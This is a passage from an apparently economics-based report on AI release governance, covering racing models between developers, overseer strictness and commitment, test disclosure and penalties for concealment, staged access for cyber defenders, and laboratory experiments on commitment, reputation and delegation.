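The case of interest is when this is negative, so that the two developers together would do best to wait. But being first also brings a later advantage, worth

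$$G = \delta(1-\lambda)(1-\lambda+\rho\lambda)\left(k-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight on the second period, $k$ is the market share that a first mover keeps, and $\rho$ is how closely the two systems' risks are related. The first mover's advantage is more valuable when the systems are similar, because it is then more likely that both turn out safe, and the first mover has a competitor to keep out only if both are safe.

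Take an example with $\lambda = 0.55$, $\rho = 0.5$, and $L$ and $\delta$ both 1. An early release then loses 0.10.

- If the first mover keeps 60 per cent of the market, being first is worth 0.03 and both developers wait.
- If it keeps 75 per cent, being first is worth 0.08. Both may wait or both may release early, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it keeps 90 per cent, being first is worth 0.13 and both release early whatever they expect.

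Choi and colleagues call the middle outcome, when both release early, a race driven by fear of missing out. Their model doesn't include an overseer, but it suggests where one would help. At 75 per cent, a developer can end the race alone if everyone knows its strict overseer will make it wait, because a rival releasing by itself would lose about 0.02. At 90 per cent, the rival gains 0.03 by releasing anyway, and the developer that waits ends up 0.08 worse off than if it had released early too.

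The middle range is probably narrower in reality than in the model, where it exists because a developer that releases alongside a rival bears only half the loss. A developer's losses from fraud claims may well shrink with its market share, but its losses from a serious security failure may not.

If tests are poor and the systems are much alike, a developer can learn more by letting its rival release first. Each may then wait for the other, even when releasing early would maximize their joint profits. A strict overseer would make such waiting more likely. That needn't be bad for the public, since Choi and colleagues find that when the possible damage is very large and the two periods matter about equally, society does best if both wait. In their model, when $L$ and $\delta$ are both 1, nobody releases early once the chance that a system is unsafe exceeds about 73 per cent. The danger deters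 developers here, unlike in Tan's race, because each one bears the losses from its own failure.

Choi and colleagues find that the right liability is the harm to society divided by $1 + C$, where $C$ is the benefit to consumers relative to the developer's profit. If the harm is 10 and consumers gain as much as the developer, the liability should be 5. This gives the two developers the right joint incentive, but each may still try to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore also favour reducing first-mover advantages and, where that is impractical, regulating releases directly.

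### How far rivals slow down

The more developers there are, the less likely it is that one can slow the rest. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part, and they can win only by taking part.

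Below that number, rivalry is less destructive, and giving each firm more resources can make the outcome safer. Above it, more resources make the outcome more dangerous. AGI arrives sooner in both cases.

If one company in this model convincingly commits to investing more in safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, according to a research summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work. This can leave every firm better off, which supports appointing a strict overseer without waiting for others. A government-backed project that puts safety before speed could have a similar effect. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim these gains only for some environments. A public project would also add a competitor, so its caution would have to outweigh the extra pressure it puts on the others.

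In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) is less optimistic about acting alone. His model follows three companies from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they use for research would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 per cent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls by much less. These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts.

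Even the company that slows down may gain less time than it expects. In Gan's model, halving the share of computing power used for research only delays the end of the period from 18 to 22.1 months, because the company's total computing power keeps growing.

Most of the pressure to race comes from the prize for being first. Gan measures risk by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. A company with no interest in winning would accept another month of delay if it lowered this total by 0.0075, while a company that wants the prize would require a reduction of 0.083, about eleven times as much. An overseer with no stake in winning could therefore slow its own company considerably, though its rivals would still want the prize. This matches the single-developer result that an overseer who doesn't want the extra sales can do better than one who wants them but worries more about harm.

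The overseer needs power over the speed of the race as well as over safety work. In Gan's model, making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the risk only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. He expects the race to continue at the same speed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, because the accord sets no speed limit.

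Gan finds that companies would also slow to the common pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. Similarly, Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open-weight models to weaken the advantage of being first. Under either proposal, someone could still misuse what a company has published. Gan acknowledges that companies also publish late, keep some research private and give foreign rivals access to whatever they release.

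### The threat to speed up again

A developer that slows down can still speed up again, and its ability to do so may keep its rival slow. After leaders of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two firms could slow down without government intervention.

In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate $g$, on a scale where a firm's top speed is 1. When the more capable system gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and falls at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the actual risks do.

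- If the effective hazard is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms can't both keep to the pace of safety research, because either would gain by racing.
- If it is between that value and $(1-g)\alpha$, the firms may both race or both keep to the safe pace.
- If it is above $(1-g)\alpha$, keeping to the safe pace remains possible, but racing at all times does not.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the hazard is always 0.9 when capability is ahead of safety, and the discount rate is 3. For each unit of its initial profit, a firm that keeps to the safe pace alongside its rival earns 0.400 in total. If it races instead, it earns 0.345 if its rival races in response and 0.417 if its rival never responds. The firm therefore does better by keeping to the safe pace only if its rival would respond.

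A very strict overseer that would never speed up, whatever a rival did, would leave the rival free to race. Strictness similarly weakened reputation by making the punishment for a breach milder. The problem disappears when the hazard is above 1, because a firm then does better at the safe pace even if its rival never responds. An overseer in the middle range needs some freedom to release sooner when a rival breaks away. But if it uses that freedom, both firms race and the risk of disaster rises.

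A firm may lose little by trying to slow down, even if the attempt fails. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slows until its rival catches up, finds that the rival never slows, and goes back to racing. It earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. The example assumes that the firm's capability starts level with safety and only slightly ahead of its rival's. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leading firm prefers to race, because pausing would reduce its growth while its existing systems continued to pose a risk. A strict overseer is therefore more useful if the developer appoints it before capability gets far ahead of safety.

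Firms also need to notice quickly when a rival speeds up. A company may have much more capable systems internally than the public has seen, and the longer they stay hidden, the bigger the lead it can build before others respond. In the example, the safe pace can be sustained with a detection delay about seven times as long when the hazard is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator.

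### Making strictness conditional

A developer that fears losing its lead could promise to appoint a strict overseer only if its rival does the same. In the example where rivals answer caution with speed, the rival would get a payoff of 4.44 by appointing one and 4 by refusing, so it would appoint one. But once both overseers are in place, either developer could raise its payoff to 6.25 by dismissing its own. The arrangement works only if both appointments are public and hard to undo.

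*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* presents an early model of such agreements. Developers can pledge to take safety precautions, but a pledge binds them only if the other side pledges too. A sanction slows down developers who break a pledge, but not those who never pledged. Suppose skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast. When skipping them carries a risk of disaster between 33 and 78 per cent, each developer has an incentive to skip them, even though the group would do better if everyone took them. Below 33 per cent, the developers as a group do better by skipping precautions, and punishing everyone who does so reduces their welfare.

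The model leaves out harm to outsiders, and its simulated developers copy whoever has done well instead of planning ahead, so it is a poor guide to when a system should be released. Its main lesson is that sanctions can target broken promises without anyone knowing exactly how risky each project is. But a developer that prefers to race can refuse to pledge, so such agreements may not constrain the company that most needs it.

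It also matters what developers promise each other. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, an unreviewed preprint, finds that voluntary commitments can sustain cooperation when they are observable and credible, but that mandatory delays can backfire. In its model, firms rush to announce a system so that the waiting period starts sooner, and the system's quality is fixed once it is announced. A minimum quality standard, by contrast, can produce the socially best release date. The objection to delays is weaker if developers use the waiting period to fix the problems testers find. Two developers would still do better to promise each other that their systems will pass certain tests than to promise to wait the same number of weeks.

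How a developer should proceed depends mainly on how much its rivals would gain by getting ahead. If customers can switch easily and rivals mostly fear being late, the developer can appoint a strict overseer alone, as long as it does so publicly. If being first wins customers for years, it needs its rival to take a matching step, or at least to expect that the developer will speed up in response to a breach. If no rival will match it and the gain from being first is large enough, appointing a strict overseer mostly gives rivals the lead. In the example where rivals respond to caution by speeding up, the developer releases a month later but its rival releases half a month earlier.

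Nobody has measured which way AI developers would respond. A developer unsure how its rivals would respond could start with a moderately strict overseer and publish the terms for raising the overseer's risk weight if a rival also appoints one. It could also state how much earlier the overseer may allow a release if no rival appoints one, and which tests a system must pass in either case.

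## What the overseer knows: testing, disclosure and approval

In the worked model of early release, the overseer sees shocks as clearly as the developer does. In practice, the developer runs most of the tests and holds the results. An overseer who depends on the developer for evidence may have the right to stop a release but not know when to use that right. A stricter overseer can make this worse, because the developer has more reason to hide bad news.

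### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the formal right to decide from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. The superior chooses the project if she finds out, and otherwise accepts the subordinate's proposal if their interests overlap enough to make this better than doing nothing.

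Suppose an overseer has a 30 per cent chance of discovering independently how a system should be released, and the developer has a 70 per cent chance. The overseer has the formal right to decide every case, but it decides on its own information in only 30 per cent of them. In another 49 per cent, only the developer knows, and the overseer approves its proposal. In the other 21 per cent, neither knows, and the system stays unreleased.

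An overseer that investigates more gains control, but the developer may then do less research, because it gains less from that research if it expects to be overruled. In a simple version of the model, the developer's chance of finding out equals the chance that the overseer does not. If the overseer's chance rises from 30 to 60 per cent, the developer's falls from 70 to 40, and the chance that at least one of them finds out falls from 79 to 76 per cent. The effect is probably weaker for AI, because developers also test systems in order to fix them.

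### How strictness reduces what the developer reports

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) asked how much an informed party will reveal when there is no penalty for lying. Their standard example fits a release gate. Let $m$ be how widely a system should be released given the evidence, from 0 for internal use to 1 for everyone, with all values equally likely. The overseer wants access equal to $m$, and the developer wants $m + b$. Each one's loss is the squared distance between the access granted and the access it wants.

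The overseer can't take an exact report at face value, because the developer would always add $b$. But the developer can credibly report a broad grade. The largest possible number of grades is the largest $N$ for which

$$2N(N-1)b < 1$$

With a gap of 0.05, there are three grades, covering values of $m$ up to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and above 0.47. The overseer sets access at the midpoint of the reported grade, so at 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A developer on the border between the lower two grades wants access of 0.18, halfway between 0.07 and 0.30, so it has no reason to misreport. With a gap of 0.2, there are only two grades, divided at 0.1. If the gap is 0.25 or more, no report is informative.

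In the release model, giving the overseer a higher risk weight widens the gap between the dates that the overseer and the developer want. A developer that appoints a stricter overseer can therefore credibly tell that person less. The next table gives the overseer's average squared error under three arrangements. In the last one, the developer chooses for itself but can't exceed a cap of $1-b$.

| Gap $b$ | Grades | Overseer decides on reports | Developer decides | Developer decides under a cap |
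|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | none | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.40 | none | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

An overseer whose only evidence is the developer's word does better to hand the decision back when the gap is below about 0.29. The economist Wouter Dessein made the general point in 2002. But the example leaves out customers' expectations, and handing the decision back would restore the early-release bias. A cap limits that bias and also gives the smallest error in every row.

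### Independent tests, disclosure and penalties

Independent tests give the overseer evidence that doesn't come through the developer. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs reveal too little about their testing for outsiders to verify safety claims or assign liability after harm. Writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls for government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers properly investigate risks.

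Independence also requires control over what to test. In an experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, researchers seeking an evaluator's approval could use private information to skew the choice of sample, and they always benefited from being able to do so. The researchers behaved much as theory predicts, but the evaluators did not, so relying on an overseer to see through selective evidence would be risky. An outside tester faces a similar problem if it receives only the version of a system, or only the tasks, that the developer chose.

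Requiring a developer to disclose its test results costs less than repeating the tests. The requirement can be unnecessary if the overseer can verify results and knows that the developer has them. A developer with excellent results would publish them, and one with good results would then publish too, to avoid looking worse than it is. The same reasoning applies to progressively weaker results until only the worst remain hidden, and the overseer can infer those from the developer's silence.

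The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails when silence might mean there is nothing to report. Suppose results are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer can hide the worst 24 per cent of results if the overseer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it ran the test, and the worst 41 per cent if the overseer thinks the chance is 50 per cent. A public register that records tests before they start would therefore make silence more informative.

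Legal duties also depend on what the law counts as reportable. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the Act defines the term only for AI systems, not for the general-purpose models inside them. A developer could therefore argue that it had nothing to report.

Penalties for concealment must account for both the developer's gain from concealing a finding and the chance of being caught. If a finding would cause a delay costing 100 million dollars, and concealment has a one in ten chance of being discovered, only a penalty above 1 billion dollars would deter it. A stricter overseer would impose a longer delay for the same finding, so the penalty must rise with strictness. Small companies may be unable to pay it. Penalties for concealment also don't stop developers from skipping tests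 because they fear the results.

The three remedies work better together. Independent tests make concealment easier to detect, a register shows which results should exist, and penalties give the developer a reason to disclose those results.

### When the developer pays for the evidence

Even an overseer who sees every result may learn too little if the developer decides when to stop testing. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model this problem with drug approval in mind. A company pays for research and gains from approval whether or not the product is good. An evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see the evidence as it arrives, and the company can give up at any time.

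They compare three arrangements:

- The company may ask for approval only once. It stops testing as soon as the evaluator would rather approve than reject.
- The evaluator can always ask for more evidence and makes no promises.
- The evaluator commits to an approval standard before the research starts.

The table applies the model to a hypothetical AI system that has a 30 per cent chance of being safe. Approval is worth 1 to the developer. The overseer gains 1 from approving the system if it is safe and loses 4 if it isn't. Testing costs 0.06 per unit of time, the discount rate is 0.12, and the tests' signal-to-noise ratio is 0.5.

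| Arrangement | Chance of safety needed for approval | Developer gives up at | Safe systems abandoned | Unsafe systems approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 80% | 12% | 31% | 7.4% |
| Overseer commits to a standard | 91% | 18% | 51% | 2.0% |
| Overseer can always ask for more | 96% | 24% | 73% | 0.5% |

The overseer wants more evidence than the developer does, partly because the developer pays for it. But a high standard makes approval less likely, so the developer abandons promising systems earlier. An overseer who commits to a lower standard approves more unsafe systems but also gets more research on doubtful ones. In the example, this raises the overseer's expected payoff by about half, from 0.039 to 0.059. The developer also gains, and Henry and Ottaviani prove that commitment never leaves either side worse off.

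This commitment is itself time-inconsistent. When the evidence reaches 91 per cent, the overseer would prefer to ask for more, because the developer has already done the research that the promise was meant to encourage. A developer that expects this will give up earlier. The overseer therefore also needs to be bound by a published standard, although its temptation is to release too late.

If research were free and delay had no cost, a committed overseer would make no mistakes. But Henry and Ottaviani find that if research or delay is costly enough, society does better when the developer can make only one request than when the overseer commits. In the example, the combined payoff is 0.095 with one request, 0.089 with a committed overseer and 0.045 with no commitment. This ranking gives the developer's profits the same weight as the overseer's gains and losses, and it is fair to the public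 only if the overseer already counts harm to everyone.

The evaluator could do still better by lowering the standard as bad results arrive, so that the company doesn't give up. An overseer of AI releases would struggle to defend this in public, because it makes approval easier for systems that have tested badly.

According to Henry and Ottaviani, the outcome is the same whether the company publishes every result or sees the results privately but can prove what they are, provided the evaluator knows how long the research lasted. As in Dye's argument, the evaluator needs to know what evidence should exist.

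They also describe how American drug law built up these powers. A 1906 act penalized false labelling, a 1938 act required companies to submit safety data before sale, and amendments in 1962 gave the regulator more control over trials, so that it could set standards before research began. An AI gate that could refuse a release but had no reliable test records would reverse that order.

### Why taxes on harm fall short

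The drug model assumes that the two sides agree on what the evidence means, but AI developers and regulators may honestly disagree. The preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator about harm to the public. The regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

A tax equal to the harm that actually occurs works if both sides have the same beliefs. Suppose a system is worth 10 million dollars to its users, and the developer can charge them the full amount. The regulator expects 15 million of harm to others, but the developer expects 4 million. The developer therefore expects to pay only 4 million in tax and releases the system.

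The regulator could tax the harm it expects from a release before the release happens. This can prevent a harmful final release, but it doesn't make the developer run a trial of the right size. A trial, which gives a few people access, is useful because it shows whether wider release would be safe. An optimistic developer expects good news and so overestimates the value of a trial. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know the developer's beliefs, and the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to reduce its tax. A single tax rate for all developers would make some trials too large and others too small.

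Guerreiro and colleagues recommend limits on the number of users instead. If the risk is low enough, the regulator allows full release immediately. Otherwise it permits a limited trial and then either approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The best number of trial users is

$$\mu = \kappa\left[\frac{\alpha\Lambda N}{\kappa}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

up to a maximum of $\kappa$, the number at which a trial is certain to be informative. $N$ is the population and $\alpha$, which is below 1, describes how the chance of learning rises with the number of users. $\Lambda$ is the expected later benefit of learning, per person, divided by the expected net harm of giving one more person access now.

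For example, let $N$ be 1 million, $\kappa$ 10,000 and $\alpha$ one half. If the regulator puts $\Lambda$ at 0.01, it allows 2,500 users, which gives an even chance of learning something. A developer that puts $\Lambda$ at 0.02 would want 10,000. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's estimate for the limit to work, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and so uses the full allowance. The limit also works if the developer can't pay for all the harm it might cause.

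This policy doesn't depend on a promise by the regulator, because the regulator does what seems best at each stage. That is true only if trials have no fixed cost. Guerreiro and colleagues note that with a fixed cost, developers would neither test nor release some systems, and the regulator would have the same reason to encourage research as in the drug model.

The claim that the policy is socially optimal is also narrower than it sounds. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer choose how innovative its system would be, and found that testing and approval did not guarantee an efficient result. In the 2026 version, the developer has already designed the system. Both versions assume trial results are public, but real developers can hide them. Competition may worsen that problem. The earlier paper describes a model by Callander and Li in which established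 firms share the regulator's interest in blocking innovations that don't improve on existing products, while new entrants, with no existing business to protect, push for approval whenever it benefits them.

The 2026 paper measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator who greatly overestimates the danger will also choose the wrong trial. The policy requires the developer to be able to withdraw the system. If the developer can't, the regulator has to approve or forbid release from the start. A trial on the developer's own servers meets this condition, but publishing open weights to a "limited" group may not.

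### Giving defenders access first

Limited access can also give defenders a head start. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. If the bank gets the AI model first, it can repair some flaws before the attacker starts. The bank's liability for harm determines how hard it works during this time.

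Full liability isn't always best. Full liability makes the bank search harder for flaws, but the attacker expects the bank to repair them and hurries to find one first. The bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents. A longer head start favours higher liability, because the bank can do more of its work while the attacker has no access. But if wider access is valuable enough, a shorter head start with partial liability is better. Depending on these costs, the best policy is to withhold the model, stage its release or release it immediately. The result assumes that the bank has few flaws to begin with.

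*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) finds a similar reaction among attackers, who may search harder at first as defenders get better at finding flaws. The chance of a successful attack never rises, though, and attackers stop searching once the product of the defenders' discovery and repair rates is high enough. An overseer could therefore use both rates to judge whether defenders are ready for wider release.

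The main result of *The Oracle's Gambit* is that defenders benefit from having a better AI model than attackers, but gain little when both sides improve together. Landolt and colleagues model a race in which defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it. Attackers need only a working exploit, which they can sometimes derive from the patch. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attack frequency in this race rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defenders' average loss falls only from 13.8 to 13.2.

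For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, they find the best head start is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it reduces the defenders' loss by 3.5 and lowers attack frequency to 0.27. For every pair of models they studied, some head start was best in at least 80 per cent of simulations.

The length of the head start is much less certain than the case for having one. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is about 12 weeks. The cost of delay is assumed, and the estimates of what each model can do come from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues say that the result identifies a strategy and not a precise duration. They add that a developer may choose a shorter head start than society would want, which is a reason to give the decision to an overseer.

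*Who Does Withholding Delay?* counts a head start as successful only if defenders deploy protection before attackers obtain a substitute model and before public release. In its baseline, the paper assumes that sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute. If defenders need 63 days on average, the figure Landolt and colleagues use for software repairs, a 24-week head start succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. If defenders need six months on average, it succeeds only about half the time, and even an unlimited head start would succeed only 68 per cent of the time, because some attackers would still find a substitute first.

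An overseer who can approve partial release therefore has to decide what the limited access is for. A trial meant to reveal harm needs users who resemble the public, and it can end when the results are clear. A head start for defenders should go to the people who maintain important software and end when they have installed enough patches or when attackers have found a substitute for the system. An overseer who releases a system to a few large banks may protect those banks but learn little about how the public would use it.

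Partial release can also make developers more willing to report problems. Suppose a delay costs the developer $100 million and a limited release costs $30 million. If the overseer can respond to a serious finding with a limited release instead of a delay, the penalty needed to deter concealment falls from about $1 billion to about $300 million.

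## Experiments with human subjects on commitment, reputation and delegation

Economists have tested parts of the theory by paying volunteers to play simplified versions of its games. In these experiments, binding commitments usually worked well, but reputation had much less effect than it can in theory. People also used delegates for reasons that had little to do with commitment, such as avoiding blame.

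### Taxing a harvest

*Commitment versus Discretion in the Peasant-Dictator Game* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters, 1995) reports an experiment in which a peasant decides how many beans to eat and how many to plant, and a dictator taxes the harvest. Suppose ten planted beans grow into fifteen. A dictator who sets the tax after planting would take the whole harvest, so the peasant plants nothing. A dictator who has to fix the tax before planting can set it just below a third. The peasant then gains slightly by planting all ten beans, and the dictator collects nearly five. In the experiment, the ability to commit significantly increased efficiency.

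The same economists later let pairs play repeatedly, so that dictators could build a reputation. Duffy and Heinemann (2021) report in *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment* that reputation was an imperfect substitute for commitment. Without commitment, efficiency was higher when planting earned a better return. This fits the theory, because a dictator then loses more by discouraging the peasant from planting.

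In another version of the game, *Noisy commitments* found that accurate commitments promoted efficiency and noisy ones impaired it, although theory predicted that reliability would make no difference. The paper's explanation is that noise changed the players' incentives and led them to respond more randomly. A release promise that customers can't interpret might have a similar effect.

### Reputation in a central bank game

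Duffy and Heinemann's experiment comes closest to the model of early release. Students played in groups of five. One, the policymaker, moved water between two containers that stood for unemployment and inflation, though the instructions never used those words. The other four forecast the amount in the inflation container and earned more for better forecasts. In the basic version, the policymaker saw their average forecast before choosing and so could surprise them. After each round, the game had a one in six chance of ending, in which case the students formed new groups.

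Apart from random noise, the policymaker's payoffs are those of the release model with a risk weight $w$ of 0.5 and a desired advantage $k$ of 20. The ideal inflation rate is 40, and a policymaker with discretion and no concern for reputation would produce 80 on average. If forecasters expect 40, the policymaker can gain at most 533 points from a one-time surprise but loses 1,600 points in a round of lost trust. With a five in six chance of another round, the threat of losing trust should keep average inflation at 40, at least when forecasters can recognize a breach.

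In the basic version, however, inflation averaged 75. The table gives the results for all seven versions. Scores are the policymaker's points as a percentage of the best possible result, in the first and last 15 rounds (or the first and last 12 when the policymaker both made announcements and revealed its choices).

| Version | Average inflation | Early score | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker commits before the forecasts | 45 | 87% | 92% |
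| Discretion | 75 | 65% | 64% |
| Discretion with non-binding announcements | 69 | 91% | 73% |
| Discretion with choices revealed afterwards | 79 | 70% | 61% |
| Announcements and revealed choices | 78 | 71% | 63% |
| Forecasters learn of shocks in advance | 75 | 68% | 65% |
| Discretion exercised by a committee of three | 67 | 78% | 84% |

In all, 480 students in Berlin and Pittsburgh played the first six versions, and 56 in Irvine, California, played the committee version.

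In the basic version, forecasters couldn't tell a deliberate surprise from random noise. Letting them see the policymaker's choice after each round did not lower inflation. This counts against relying on a public record of release decisions to make reputation work. Outsiders who see a breach still have to respond strongly enough to deter the next one, which may have been difficult for four students who could only submit separate forecasts.

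Announcements worked for a while because forecasters partly believed them. Forecasts rose by about 0.41 for each extra unit of inflation the policymaker announced, but by only 0.21 when forecasters could check the announcements afterwards. The policymakers' high early scores came partly from forecasters' mistakes, since inflation that exceeds the forecast lowers unemployment. As the game went on, policymakers who made unchecked announcements chose higher inflation and their scores fell. A new safety framework could similarly benefit a developer until its customers learn how reliable its promises are.

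Duffy and Heinemann find that committees earned more than single policymakers, though the difference was only marginally significant, and less than policymakers who could commit. The committees' results look encouraging for release boards, but the committees also had more practice, because their members kept their role for the whole session while single policymakers changed with each new game. There were only eight committees, and just one came close to the ideal result.

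Unemployment also varied more under discretion than under commitment, with a standard deviation of 19.5 against 16.6, even though the supposed advantage of discretion is flexibility. Policymakers should have offset about two thirds of each shock, but in the basic version they offset only 28 per cent, and frequent changes of policymaker added further swings. In the worked example, an overseer who under-reacted in the same proportion would lose about two thirds of their advantage over a rigid release date. An overseer therefore needs to respond well to events as well as be strict.

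Duffy and Heinemann describe an earlier experiment by Jasmina Arifovic and Thomas Sargent that had a more hopeful result. In three quarters of its sessions, policymakers and forecasters learned to reach the ideal outcome, though some later slipped back. Duffy and Heinemann think the results may differ because the policymakers in the earlier experiment chose at the same time as the forecasters, so they couldn't exploit a forecast they had already seen. An AI developer is more like the policymakers in Duffy and Heinemann's experiment, because it knows which customers have signed before it decides when to release.

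People may feel bound by promises that nobody can enforce. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, separated the effect of making a promise from the effect of the expectations it creates. Subjects decided how to treat a partner, and some partners had received their promise from somebody else. Subjects were not more cooperative when another person's promise had raised their partner's expectations, and Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their own word. By that logic, an executive would feel more bound by a release promise they made personally than by one inherited from a predecessor.

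### Delegates in bargaining

Using a delegate can change the outcome of a negotiation even when it doesn't bind anyone to a course of action. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide a sum of money and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Proposers obtained a larger share when they used a delegate, whether delegation was mandatory or optional. Responders may have found it harder to blame the proposer, or may not have wanted to punish the delegate.

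In Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment, responders who used a delegate without the proposer observing it received less, because proposers thought the delegate would accept tougher offers. The theory of secret mandates predicts only that hidden strictness has no effect, but this result suggests a worse outcome, since people may assume a delegate they can't observe is soft. If a developer announces an overseer but keeps the mandate secret, customers might expect earlier releases than they did before.

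### Which delegates owners choose

Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, tested the prediction that owners gain by appointing aggressive managers when firms compete on quantity. In Berlin, 72 students played the owners and managers of competing firms for 15 "years". Each year the owners chose between a contract that rewarded profit alone and one that added a bonus for sales. Everyone saw the contracts, and then the managers decided how much to produce.

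In theory, every owner should offer the bonus, but owners did so in only about a fifth of cases. In one version, none of the 12 owners offered it in the last five years. The next table shows why, using average profits from the working paper by Huck, Müller and Normann (2000). Each figure is the profit of the owner whose contract is listed first.

| | Profit contract, rival the same | Bonus, rival has profit contract | Profit contract, rival has bonus | Bonus, rival the same |
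|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 400 | 450 | 260 | 290 |
| Same rival throughout | 416 | 293 | 272 | 253 |
| New rival each year, four output decisions | 414 | 332 | 295 | 265 |
| New rival each year, one output decision | 358 | 343 | 259 | 238 |

In theory, the bonus raises the owner's profit whatever the rival does, but in the experiment it reduced that profit in every case. Managers without a bonus who faced a rival with one should have cut production to 16, but they produced between 21 and 23 on average. Huck and colleagues suggest that these managers disliked earning less than their rival and were willing to lose money to prevent it.

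This result weakens the case for a bold delegate when rivals respond to caution by speeding up. If rivals refuse to back down, as these managers did, such a delegate brings little or no advantage. But a student lost very little by refusing to back down, whereas a company that has lost most of its customers may be unable to do the same. Owners also could not choose a cautious contract, so the experiment doesn't show how a rival would respond to a strict overseer.

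### Delegating to avoid responsibility

People may delegate a decision in order to act more selfishly. In three experiments in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Someone who hires repeatedly can keep an agent who gives little and replace one who gives more, without ever personally refusing to share.

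A developer could likewise keep reviewers who rarely object and then describe each launch as independently approved. In Hamman and colleagues' experiments, the harm falls on the recipient, whereas in Rogoff's theory it falls on the party that appoints the delegate. A developer bears only part of the harm from early release, so it is more likely to choose a lenient overseer where most of the harm falls on others.

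*Lying about Delegation*, by Sutan and Vranceanu, reviews earlier experiments in which people punished a selfish decision less when the person responsible had delegated it. If customers and regulators react the same way, an overseer's approval could protect the reputation of a developer that releases too soon.

Sutan and Vranceanu then tested whether people would pretend to delegate. Their 255 participants in Dijon played an ultimatum game over 200 units of experimental money, with a third player added. If the responder accepted, the proposer kept 120 units after openly making a generous offer, or 160 after secretly making a selfish one and claiming that the third player had chosen it. The third player received 10 units for posing as the decision-maker.

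Many proposers told this lie. One in five potential delegates refused to take part in it, but many accepted. Responders accepted poor offers more readily in versions that allowed the lie, and most readily when delegates could refuse the role. That last result is a problem for overseers whose main protection is the right to resign, because outsiders may assume that an overseer who stays has real authority, even if leadership makes the decisions.

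*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) found that people often kept the right to decide even when they would have earned more by giving it up. Similarly, bargainers in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) used binding commitments less than theory predicts. A developer's leaders may therefore keep control of releases even if a strict overseer would make the company better off.

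### Small stakes and missing tests

The sums in these experiments were small. Students in Duffy and Heinemann's experiment earned about $37.50 on average for a session of two to three hours. Each game lasted about six rounds, after which the students started again in new groups, so no one kept a ruined reputation for long. The game had no rare disaster that could end play for everyone or harm people outside the experiment. Players could also learn from frequent mistakes, which a developer cannot do with catastrophes.

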